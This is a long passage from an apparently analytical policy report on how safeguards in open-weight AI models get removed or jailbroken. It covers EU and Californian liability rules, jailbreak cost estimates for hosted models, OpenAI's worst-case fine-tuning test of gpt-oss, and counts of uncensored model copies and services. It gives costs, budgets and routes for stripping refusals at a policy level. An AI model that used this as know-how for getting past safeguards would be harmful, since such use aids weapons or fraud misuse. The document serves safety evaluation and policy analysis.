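The Commission explains that training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) multiplied by the number of training examples. It chose a relative threshold so as to treat large and small models alike. In a modification the number of parameters, *P*, usually stays the same, so it cancels:

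(*P* × *n*_new) / (*P* × *n*_original) = *n*_new / *n*_original.

In effect, a modifier crosses the Commission's threshold by training on at least a third as much material as the original developer, counting repeated passes over the same data. Casper and colleagues say pretraining usually uses trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). A hundred harmful examples of 1,000 tokens each are more than enough to undo some safeguards, but they total about a ten-millionth of one trillion tokens.

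Removal also uses far less computing time than the threshold. The European Commission describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking and acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet it. Its *General FAQ* presents this as a benefit, because most people who adapt a model can do so without taking on a provider's duties.

A stricter reading is possible. The general test mentions a significant change in systemic risk, which removing the refusals from a very capable model might well cause. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge interprets the guidelines as requiring a judgement in each case, with the one-third threshold as a presumption. The FAQ is narrower and describes modifiers as becoming providers in exceptional circumstances, when they cross that threshold. Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ binds the courts. In 2026 the Commission's AI Office issued further answers. According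 to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, these make a modifier's duties depend on the level of modification and on who has operational control of the result. CADE adds that the office has so far worked mainly through technical discussions with companies. An anonymous person who removes a model's refusals at home is unlikely to join these discussions.

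The Commission's reasoning may matter more than the number. It wants those who make large modifications to take on the duties for systemic risk because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a change will alter the risk. That suggests providers can foresee the effects of smaller changes. The loss of a model's refusals is as foreseeable as any, since people have been publishing such removals for several years. On this reading, the original provider should have allowed for that loss before release, though the Commission does not spell this out in its passage on modifiers.

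A Californian bill, SB 1047, would have used a similar threshold differently, by making the original developer responsible for small modifications. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill applied to "covered models", initially defined as those that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a new covered model. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* also requires the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million, a condition that a California State Assembly committee analysis omits.

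A copy fine-tuned with computing power below the threshold counted as a derivative of the original model, according to Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm that summarised the bill as it stood that July. So did a copy altered after training in some other way. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* extended restrictions on the developer to these derivatives. Foley & Lardner report that a developer could not publicly release a model or its derivative if this carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If someone had used a little computing power to remove a covered model's refusals, the bill would have treated the result as a version of the developer's own product.

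Under the European criterion, someone who cheaply removes a model's safeguards normally takes on no provider duties, while the Californian bill would have required the original developer to consider such removal in advance. Neither rule would have detected or stopped it. The Californian bill didn't need to, because it put pressure on a known company before release, but it would have made developers answerable for acts they could neither see nor prevent. That would have given them a strong reason not to publish weights at all. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

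A newer European rule applies regardless of how large a modification is or how long it took. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers must comply by 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems put on the market for this purpose, systems that lack reasonable measures to prevent it, and people who use a system to make such images. Enforcement still depends on finding the offender, which is easier with an app that advertises for customers than with a private copy. But acting against such apps may be enough to reach many casual users, who rely on them because they couldn't modify a model themselves.

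### Pricing a safeguard in dollars

In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tried to measure how well four leading hosted models were protected. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much it costs to find a *universal jailbreak*, defined as a way of prompting that succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. The team assembled candidate attacks from 67 known techniques, tested 1,000 random combinations on each model, and then tested 500 combinations that experts had put together.

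| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attempts | Among 500 expert attempts | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Lower bound only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Lower bound only |

Timm and colleagues estimate that the cost varies more than a hundredfold between models, which implies a figure above $5,800 for the most resistant. They could give only lower bounds for the two models that withstood every attempt, because a failed search shows that success is rare but cannot rule it out. They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can be more powerful. Other ways of estimating the cost changed the dollar amounts but not the ranking of the models.

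The price of an attack depends heavily on the attacker's skill. By the counts in the table, an expert combination was about 12 times as likely as a random one to work against Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro. A single dollar figure therefore describes only one kind of attacker. To show how well a safeguard separates casual from determined users, testers would need a price for each skill level, including what an ordinary user pays once an expert has published the method.

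Testers can also measure the cost of removing safeguards from open weights in dollars, and a hosted model is not always more expensive to misuse. A jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost about $58. That is less than Lermen and colleagues spent on Llama 2 in 2023 (under $200) and less than the cost for Kimi K2.5 (under $500), but far more than the $2.50 for Llama 3 70B. These comparisons are inexact because the published removal costs mostly leave out the expert's time, and because a jailbreak works only until the provider notices and repairs the flaw or closes the account, while a modified copy lasts as long as its owner keeps the file.

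The prices are easier to compare over the same period of access. If a jailbreak costs *c* and works for *L* months before the provider fixes the flaw, then *t* months of access cost about *ct*/*L*. If Grok's provider fixed the flaw every month, which is only an assumption, a year of access would cost about $700 at the measured price, against a single payment of $2.50 for the modified Llama. The price of jailbreaking a hosted model can also rise. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, though Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four fields.

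Someone stopped by one model's safeguards could also look for a more compliant model, as Timm and colleagues warn. The difficulty that deters a person is therefore that of misusing the easiest model good enough for the purpose, and strengthening any other model's safeguards doesn't change it. If an equally capable model will answer more easily, this weakens the case for counting the difficulty of removing an open-weight model's refusals as protection. It also weakens the case against releasing that model, since the release then adds little to what people could already do. Bengio and colleagues call this added amount the *marginal risk*, and warn that small additions from successive releases can accumulate into a large one.

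The cost of misusing a released snapshot can hardly rise, because nobody can repair the copies that people already have. Attackers can keep using the cheapest method found so far, and both hardware and tools tend to get cheaper. The cost that testers measure on release day is therefore at best an upper limit on later costs.

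## The view that a worst-case test survives release but ages

Even if anyone can modify a released model, and the cost of doing so never rises, a tester can still make a useful claim by testing what a capable adversary could turn the model into, rather than how it behaves as released. This worst-case claim is that *h(v)* stays below the danger line τ for every version *v* in *T(w, B)*.

Publishing the weights does not void this claim, because it already assumes that the adversary has them. The claim also holds when outsiders can't see which version someone is running. If a company replaces its tested copy with a stripped one as soon as the inspectors leave, the claim still applies, because both copies are in *T(w, B)*. The tradeoff is that the tester can't promise that the model will refuse. A model passes if its stripped and retrained versions are still not dangerous enough to matter.

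Tse and colleagues build their framework for open-weight models on this idea. They want assessors to track the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible, and they would allow an unrestricted release only if the risk stays broadly acceptable for maliciously fine-tuned variants as well as for the original. But that envelope may be different three years after the test, so the result can go out of date.

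### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The best-documented worst-case test is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) begin by criticizing earlier releases, whose developers had reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Those figures describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would modify. The OpenAI team therefore acted as the attacker in its own test.

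Their imagined attacker has technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the ability to collect specialised data, and a large computing budget, for example seven figures in dollars. The attacker cannot afford to train a comparable model from scratch. The team used OpenAI's best training methods to approximate the most sophisticated attackers of this kind.

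They first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. These are two of the three areas tracked under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a capability is dangerous. They left out the third, AI self-improvement, because they thought the model was far from dangerous there.

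The framework's important level is *High*, which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below High in both areas, so the team used o3 as the main comparison. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals and also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They trained gpt-oss on biology tasks and on using a web browser.

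| Biology test | What it covers | Tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that textbooks leave out | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a threat | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
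| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in protocols that cannot be found online | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Laboratory biology and virology | About level on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |

The tuned model did better than human experts on long written answers but not on debugging protocols. Most of the tests are harmless stand-ins for difficult steps in making a weapon, so they measure the danger only indirectly.

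In cybersecurity the extra training achieved little. The team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system, and kept professional-level challenges for the final test. The model improved slightly on these, but within the margin of error, and no version scored higher than o3. No model, including o3, succeeded in simulated computer networks without hints. The team estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. Wallace and colleagues think this number of attempts may be practical for well-resourced attackers searching open-source code in private, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

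They concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available, without substantially advancing the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt oss* model card, published with the weights, records that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests. The results contributed to the decision to publish.

The team ran its evaluations on a near-final version of the model, so the tested file and the published one would have different digests. This would be a serious defect in a test of refusals, but it matters less for a worst-case test, because two late versions presumably differ little compared with what an attacker could change anyway.

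### What METR accepted and questioned

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its published account to OpenAI for approval. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it removed a passage comparing the published paper with an earlier draft because OpenAI considers such drafts confidential.

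For the review, OpenAI would consider only recommendations that related to catastrophic risk, improved the testing, and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish it. METR received an early draft with preliminary results on a different model (the closed o4-mini), along with a description of the training data and transcripts of the tests.

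METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented eight and partly met a ninth. OpenAI accepted five of the seven suggestions for drawing more capability out of the model, but only two of the six for additional evaluations and benchmarks.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. In OpenAI's earlier testing, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all but ProtocolQA, so a mistake in that test could have affected the whole judgement. An early version of the test overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. OpenAI also added training material that resembled the test more closely, which gave the tuned model a better chance of doing well. METR considered both points resolved.

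METR was not satisfied about the danger line, because OpenAI has not published criteria for calling a model High, such as which expert baselines the model would have to beat. When METR raised this again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders therefore have some evidence about *h(v)* but do not know τ. They can check that the tuned gpt-oss did no better overall than o3, but they have to take OpenAI's word that o3 is safely below the line. METR suggests that developers publish their thresholds, or at least show them to outside reviewers before testing starts.

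METR also points out that a biotechnology start-up might do major retraining for its own legitimate purposes and then publish the result, which others could develop further. The study's budget for the attacker did not allow for that, and OpenAI did not ask METR to consider it.

### The gap between intact and stripped models

Few developers have OpenAI's resources for such a test. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer software for a much cheaper one. The team, from FAR.AI, built it to remove a model's refusals and test the model before and after. For each version *v* it measures two things. One is accuracy, *a(v)*, on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that test knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The questions themselves are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The other is compliance, *c(v)*, the share of openly harmful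 requests that the model answers. The product,

*E(v)* = *a(v)* × *c(v)*,

is the model's *effective dangerous capability*. The safety gap is the value of *E* for the stripped version minus its value for the original.

Dombrowski and colleagues tried this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3 (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion). In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose with size, from about 55% to about 85%. Removing the refusals hardly changed accuracy, but it raised the share of harmful requests the models answered from typically under 5% to as much as 95%.

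This is why the gap widens with scale. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that every original answers 5% of harmful requests and every stripped version 90%. For the smallest Llama model the gap is

0.55 × 0.90 − 0.55 × 0.05 ≈ 0.47,

and for the largest it is

0.85 × 0.90 − 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 0.72.

Larger models know more, so removing their refusals exposes more dangerous capability. With refusals intact, models of every size score close to zero, except Llama 3.3 70B, which complied more readily. A developer that tested only intact models could therefore be falsely reassured by steady low scores while the danger behind the refusals grew. Tse and colleagues advise developers to estimate the gap between intact and stripped models before training, when they can still choose the model's size.

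The measure is rough. A model that complied with every request but guessed at random among four answers would score 0.25 despite knowing nothing. The measure also assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as well as harmless ones, which Dombrowski and colleagues admit may overstate the risk. They studied only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

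The toolkit is a more limited test than OpenAI's. It removes refusals but does not try to teach the model anything, which is why accuracy stays the same. An attacker with more resources could do both, so the worst case is at least as bad as the model with its refusals removed and may be considerably worse.

### Why the result ages

A worst-case claim can start out true and become false while the published file stays the same. The budget *B* buys more each year, so the set *T(w, B)* grows. People also get better at using each version, so *h(v)* rises even for versions that existed on the day of the test.

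Better ways of drawing out capability affect both. Casper and colleagues describe "capability overhangs", abilities that did not appear in the developer's standard tests but that a little further training, or letting the model work through a problem repeatedly, can bring out. They consider these poorly understood for open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues also say they may have fallen short because they had relatively little specialised data and gave the model only basic tools, although other researchers had got better results from software that keeps track of progress and divides a task among several agents.

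Most of the model's failures in the cybersecurity test came from general weaknesses, such as losing time on slow commands, mishandling its tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon. New tools around the model, such as a program that tracked the time and prompted it to persist, might correct some of these without changing its weights. OpenAI's team gained little from a simple tool of this kind, which had the model choose among several possible next steps, but it is unknown how much a better one would gain in 2028.

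Attackers will also have stronger models to help with training. For part of the biology training, OpenAI's team had o3 insert errors into laboratory protocols, then trained gpt-oss to find them. A later attacker could use a much better model to prepare such material or demonstrate solutions, and eventually could use an open-weight model, which its developer cannot monitor. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so attackers would not have to wait long.

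Computing power gets cheaper too, and this is the easiest part to calculate. Suppose that making a dangerous version of some model costs $1,000,000 on the day of its release, and that the cost falls by a factor of three each year. The factor is an assumption, not a measured rate. After three years the same modification costs

$1,000,000 / 3³ ≈ $37,000.

A company or a well-funded criminal group could have paid the original price, and many individuals could pay the later one. The later price depends heavily on how fast the cost falls. If the cost halves each year, the modification still costs $125,000 after three years, and if it falls tenfold each year, it costs $1,000. Volkov's forecast for 2025 covered that whole range. The cost may also fall more slowly than the price of computing, because people's time does not get cheaper in the same way. If $200,000 of the million pays for specialists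 and only the rest falls threefold a year, the price after three years is about $230,000.

### How long a passed test lasts

In that example somebody already knows what the dangerous modification costs. A developer whose model passes knows only that the cost is higher than the budget it spent trying to make the model dangerous. If the cost is just slightly higher, the claim for that budget could fail within weeks.

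The test says more about poorer attackers. Let *B*_test be the amount that testers spent without success, *B*_claim the budget of the attacker they want to rule out, and *r* the factor by which costs fall each year. If nothing changes except the price, the claim holds for at least

*t* = ln(*B*_test / *B*_claim) / ln *r*

years. The table applies this to a test that cost $1,000,000.

| Attacker's budget | Costs halve each year | Costs fall threefold each year | Costs fall tenfold each year |
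|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 0 years | 0 years | 0 years |
| $100,000 | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| $10,000 | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| $1,000 | 10 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |

Developers can also use the formula to plan a test. If prices fall threefold each year, a developer that wants to rule out attackers with $1,000,000 for three years has to spend $27,000,000 on the test. But the formula allows only for falling prices. If a new training method makes the old one obsolete, the test may hold for a much shorter time, so the figures in the table are reliable only as long as the testers' methods remain close to the best.

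The claim for a given budget lapses in the sense that it becomes false at one moment, when a dangerous modification first becomes possible within that budget. But nobody knows that moment in advance, so reasonable confidence in the test falls gradually. On this view, the decay is in what people know about the model, and a developer would be sensible to publish an expiry date with the result.

### A later test cannot withdraw the model

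For a hosted model, an expiry date would be a reminder to retest and, if necessary, change or close the service. Anyone can retest an open-weight model, but a bad result does not remove the copies already downloaded. Tse and colleagues would suspend the release of a model that crosses one of their red lines. If a model crosses one after release, they can only recommend responses by the wider ecosystem.

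Such responses can still be worthwhile. The companies or agencies that would have to deal with an attack could prepare for one, and the developer could hold back its next model. But a retest cannot reverse the decision to release the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* gives this as a reason why there is so much pressure to get pre-release testing right.

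It is also unclear what should prompt a retest. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the affected tests after a material change in the model's training data, training methods, architecture, tools or method of release. The developer makes nearly all of these changes. But a released model can become more dangerous without any of them, if someone else publishes a better training method or the price of computing falls. Tse and colleagues also ask developers to review periodically whether the general growth in capabilities has shifted the threshold for release, which comes closer to what is needed.

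In the same framework, τ, the level at which a capability becomes unacceptable, depends partly on how well society can withstand the harm. If DNA suppliers screen orders more carefully or software makers fix flaws faster, a model that was too dangerous in one year might be tolerable a few years later. Because τ can rise along with *h(v)*, the shelf life depends on which rises faster.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

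OpenAI based its conclusion about gpt-oss on two comparisons. The first, with the High level, concerns *absolute risk*, the harm that someone could do with the model. The second, with models that people could already use, concerns *marginal risk*, the harm that the release adds.

Let *H* be the worst-case score of the new model and *A* the best score that an attacker could reach without it. A simple measure of marginal risk is

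*M* = max(0, *H* − *A*).

The baseline *A* is difficult to measure, and OpenAI's study has errors in both directions. Wallace and colleagues did not tune the rival open-weight models as they had tuned gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models and probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss added. They also compared gpt-oss with o3, using o3 without refusals as an upper bound on what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. This comparison understates what gpt-oss added for anyone who could not get past the real o3's safeguards.

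The baseline also moves. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 80 points on some test, the best open-weight model scores 60, and developers consider a release acceptable if it adds no more than five points. A model scoring 65 passes and becomes the new baseline, which allows a release at 70, then 75, then 80. The fourth release is dangerous, even though each one stayed within the five-point limit. Wallace and colleagues warn of this sequence and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

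The same movement makes an old release look safer over time. The model that scored 65 added five points when it came out, but once a rival scores 75, repeating the comparison will show that the older model adds nothing. Its marginal risk is then zero, in the sense that withdrawing it, if that were possible, would make no difference. Its absolute risk can still grow, because the model is at least as useful to an attacker as before, and probably more useful, since its own worst-case score has risen in the meantime.

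Rules that tie the amount of testing to the frontier have a similar effect. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for an open-weight release that exceeds the best closed models, standard testing for one that matches them, and lighter measures for one well below them. A model well below the frontier in 2027 might be more capable than one that matched it in 2025, but would get less scrutiny.

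OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because a developer can do so little after publishing weights. That could also be a reason to give marginal risk less weight. A model that adds little risk on the day of release will still be available when a much cheaper modification can make it dangerous, and its developer will be unable to withdraw it. Comparing a model with its rivals is a reasonable way to judge the immediate effect of publishing it, but not how long it will remain safe.

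### How rigorous the tests are, and how rare

The most serious objection to this view is that nobody yet knows how to do the test properly. The Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for such tests but also states that it remains unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering.

Strictly, simulated tampering gives a lower bound on what attackers could extract, although Tse and colleagues write that it gives tighter upper bounds. If the testers' best attempt scores 60, the worst case is at least 60, and the claim that it is below 80 depends on how hard and how cleverly they tried. OpenAI's team provided some evidence of effort. In cybersecurity, none of the alternative methods they tried added more than four percentage points, which suggests that they were near a plateau. But other teams or later methods might get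 further than one team did with the methods of 2025.

Casper and colleagues also fault research on tamper resistance for concentrating on fine-tuning. People can also alter a model by merging it with another, deleting some of its weights or training a new model on its answers, and researchers have not yet tested defences systematically against the full range of methods. A safeguard that withstands one kind of attack often fails against another. Without a standard set of attacks, two developers can both report a worst-case test and mean very different things, and a developer that wants to publish has some reason to choose the milder test.

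These objections weaken the claim, but even a weak worst-case test is better evidence about a released model than a refusal score, provided that the developer reports what it tried and how much it spent. Most developers report neither. According to the Singapore Consensus, malicious fine-tuning tests are uncommon in practice. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four approaches to evaluating open-weight models and looked for them in 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none. Dombrowski and colleagues found that Meta had reported assessing its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but not how it did so or what it found.

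*Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that its Swiss developers test each release candidate alongside a version with refusals removed, in areas such as weapons, disinformation and child sexual abuse material. They also give early access to outside evaluators, including a government laboratory that examines chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities, and their safety lead's recommendation informs the decision to release. Removing refusals costs an attacker far less than the specialised training that OpenAI simulated, so a pass on this test rules out only attackers with smaller budgets. If both costs fall at the same rate, the result will probably expire sooner.

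## Whether one modified copy serves everyone

The graded-cost view assumes that each user who wants a modified model has to modify it themselves. The example of the 100,000 holders depended on this assumption, because each holder decided alone whether to modify the model and the rest kept the tested version. But anyone who modifies a model can publish the result. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team or a well-resourced actor can strip a model's safeguards and re-release it, and that ordinary users can then simply download and run it. The difficulty of removing safeguards would then restrain casual users only until the first skilled person shares a copy.

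### Two cents each

Suppose that the first modifier spends $200, the upper limit of what Lermen and colleagues spent on Llama 2, and that 10,000 people download the result. The cost per download is

$200 / 10,000 = $0.02.

At $500, the limit for Kimi K2.5, each user's share would be five cents. Even these figures overstate what later users pay, because a modifier who publishes the file for free bears the whole cost. If *F* is the cost of removing the safeguards and *u* is the cost of finding and running a modified copy, the first modifier pays *F* + *u* and everyone else pays *u*. A tester who measures how hard a safeguard is to remove learns *F*, but the casual user's decision depends on *u*.

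Somebody still has to be willing to pay *F* and share the result. In the earlier example about ten of the 100,000 holders modify their copy each month. If one modifier in ten publishes, one should expect one published copy a month, and the chance that at least one exists is

1 − *e*^(−1) ≈ 63% after one month, and 1 − *e*^(−3) ≈ 95% after three.

Once someone shares a modified copy, the other holders can switch to it without any skill, so it no longer makes sense to assume that each has the same small chance of modifying the model. The number who switch depends on how many want to.

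Actual waits seem shorter, judging by the 20 days for Llama 3 70B and the 90 minutes one tool's author claimed for Gemma 4.

### Counting the copies

NPR reported in May 2026 (via WXXI News) that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models modified by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. According to The Irish Times, the same tool author claimed that people had used his software to make more than 3,500 modified models since its release the previous year, and that others had downloaded them 13 million times.

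Researchers have made larger searches. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gathered 17,104 candidates from Hugging Face and trained a classifier to recognise modified models from their descriptions and from the models and datasets they were built from. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched the same site for words that publishers use to advertise missing safeguards. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) goes further by separating the originals, whose makers removed the safeguards, from copies that others compressed and repackaged for ordinary computers.

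| Who counted | Date | Number found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR, via WXXI News | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Covers one method of removal |
| Tool's author, via The Irish Times | May 2026 | Over 3,500 | His own claim about his own software |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Mostly inferred by a classifier |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Search terms included role-play, which need not involve removing safeguards |
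| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies | One automated classification, which no person checked |

These numbers count web pages, and several pages can hold the same model in different formats. In the 10a Labs figures, each original has an average of 2.4 repackaged copies. If NPR's 6,000 models had the same mix, they would include only about 1,800 distinct modifications. The copies are unevenly distributed. One producer's 192 originals account for roughly 1,800 of them, an average of more than nine each, while the remaining originals average fewer than two.

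The growth is easier to trust than the totals. 10a Labs found about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before an automated removal tool came out in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. By its figures, somewhat more than half of the later originals, or about 800 by early March, came from that tool. The author's figure of 3,500 is plausible for May if he included repackaged copies, but would be hard to reconcile with these figures if he meant originals.

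### Downloads and the people behind them

Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads for the 8,608 pages, with figures missing for 837 of them. One popular original model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with about seven billion parameters, had 38.4 million, so thousands of modified models together were about as popular as that one original. If the tool author's figure of 13 million is right, however, his software alone added downloads equal to nearly a third of Sokhansanj's total in its first half-year or so.

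Download counts don't show how many people use a model. Hugging Face doesn't publish figures per person, and Sokhansanj notes that someone who runs a model on a new device or a newly rented machine will often download it again. These repeat downloads inflate the count, but the count can also be too low, because one person can pass the file to many others or put it behind a website that thousands use.

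Nobody seems to have published the share of downloads that modified copies take from the originals. *Economies of Open Intelligence* comes closest. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) breaks down Hugging Face downloads by how a model was derived, and puts models made by ordinary supervised fine-tuning at 21%, models with continued pretraining at 16% and compressed versions at 4%. It doesn't single out the removal of safeguards, which is only one of many reasons to adapt a model. Sokhansanj's totals allow a crude estimate. If there were ten originals as popular as the Qwen model, the modified copies would have

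43.1 / (384 + 43.1) ≈ 10%

of the combined downloads. The platform hosted over two million models at the time, so the true share is probably lower. Either way, most people who download an open-weight model are apparently not looking for one without safeguards.

They may not be the people who matter, though. According to NPR, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used such a model to research explosives for an attack, and a member of a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls got a recommendation for a removal tool. These are anecdotes, and the first claim may be false, but they suggest that people with bad intentions hear about modified models from one another.

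10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend one of the modified models. Its classifier labelled 411 of them as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or malware. The other three-quarters could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. About 110 of the applications refer to the messaging service Telegram, where a bot can let people use a modified model without installing it. But the 1,643 applications had only about 11,600 stars (users' bookmarks) in total, an average of seven each, so most of them probably reached few people.

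### What the downloader gets

A free copy would be of little use if removing the safeguards had ruined the model. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five originals on 50 unsafe requests. On average, the originals complied with 19.2% of the requests and the modified models with 80%. Of the modified models' answers, 2.6% were nonsense and 0.6% were errors, while the originals produced neither. This small loss of quality agrees with the general ability tests by Lermen and colleagues.

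The copies vary, however. When Lin and colleagues sent 55 harmful prompts to a sample of models, the modified ones answered 69% and the others 23%. Someone who picks a modified copy at random might find that it still refuses a fifth to a third of such requests. They can download another, and newcomers can use download counts to find the copies other people prefer. Both Sokhansanj and Lin and colleagues measured whether a model complied and how harmful its answer looked, but neither checked whether dangerous instructions would work.

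Removing refusals adds no knowledge, and small models contain less knowledge than large ones, as Dombrowski and colleagues found. The copies that are easiest to run therefore provide the least knowledge.

### The machine to run it on

For a later user, the main part of *u* is often the computer. The memory that a model's weights need is simple to work out:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

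Developers usually publish models at 16 bits per weight. Repackagers commonly compress them to four bits, with some loss of quality. Sokhansanj describes mid-range consumer graphics cards as having 16 to 24 gigabytes of memory, and the last column below uses 24.

| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | 24-gigabyte cards needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 1 |
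| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | 2 |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | 3 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 21 |

The table covers only the weights, and running a model takes more than that. It still shows why modified copies cluster among smaller models. Models with three to eight billion parameters make up 41% of the modified copies that 10a Labs found, and the most common size in Sokhansanj's data was about eight billion. An ordinary gaming computer can run models of this size, but few people own the equipment to run one with a trillion parameters.

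Convenience seems to matter as well as hardware. 10a Labs found that the number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, before the surge in modified models and around the time a popular software library made the models much easier to install. It concludes that a modified model reaches few application developers in practice until somebody has compressed it and put it where people can install it easily. Sokhansanj's data suggest otherwise, since compressed versions made up 47.5% of the pages but only 10.1% of the downloads. The two findings may be compatible if people install the compressed versions through other sites, which Sokhansanj did not count. If 10a Labs is right, a little extra trouble still deters many people, as the graded-cost view predicts, but volunteers are steadily making modified models easier to install.

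### Renting access to a modified model

Users can also avoid needing the hardware themselves by using a model that someone else runs. Around the beginning of September 2026, a start-up in Palo Alto launched a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 without most of its safeguards, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Z.AI had released the original the month before, after the staged process described earlier. The start-up says its product "doesn't say no" and claims that it keeps the original's skill at reasoning and coding unchanged. Gizmodo calls the model the company's latest, so the company had probably sold something similar before.

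The trade publication SC Media reports that customers use the service through a browser or an API. They need neither the skill to modify the model nor the machines to run it. The company's intended customers are security testers, who need a model that will imitate an attacker. One of its founders says the goal is to let defenders move as fast as possible. Some cybersecurity firms find such tools useful, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves.

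10a Labs describes a larger company that also sells access to models without safeguards. They are a few of the 144 models it offers, most of which are mainstream. The company commissioned one of them from a well-known maker of modified models, and volunteers then repackaged that model 73 times. It charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its unrestricted models, so submitting a 1,000-token question costs a fiftieth of a cent, before the charge for the answer. Such services were rare not long ago. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one modified model among the 529 on a large marketplace for hosted models.

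Hosted access makes a modified model easier to use, but it also brings back an operator, who has the same controls as any other host and whom investigators can find. The Palo Alto start-up says that it won't generate text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, and SC Media reports that it is working on preventing violence. The company had not yet introduced robust identity checks, which would have given it more control over its customers. Someone planning a serious crime might avoid a service that can keep records, but hosting removes nearly all of the remaining effort for curious or impatient people, who would never have set up a model at home.

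### Taking the copies down

Hosting platforms could raise *u* by removing modified models. Tse and colleagues consider these platforms one of the main remaining points of control once weights are public, and suggest that they check who their users are and monitor use. They also note that restrictions attached to an original model do not reliably carry over when somebody uploads a modified version.

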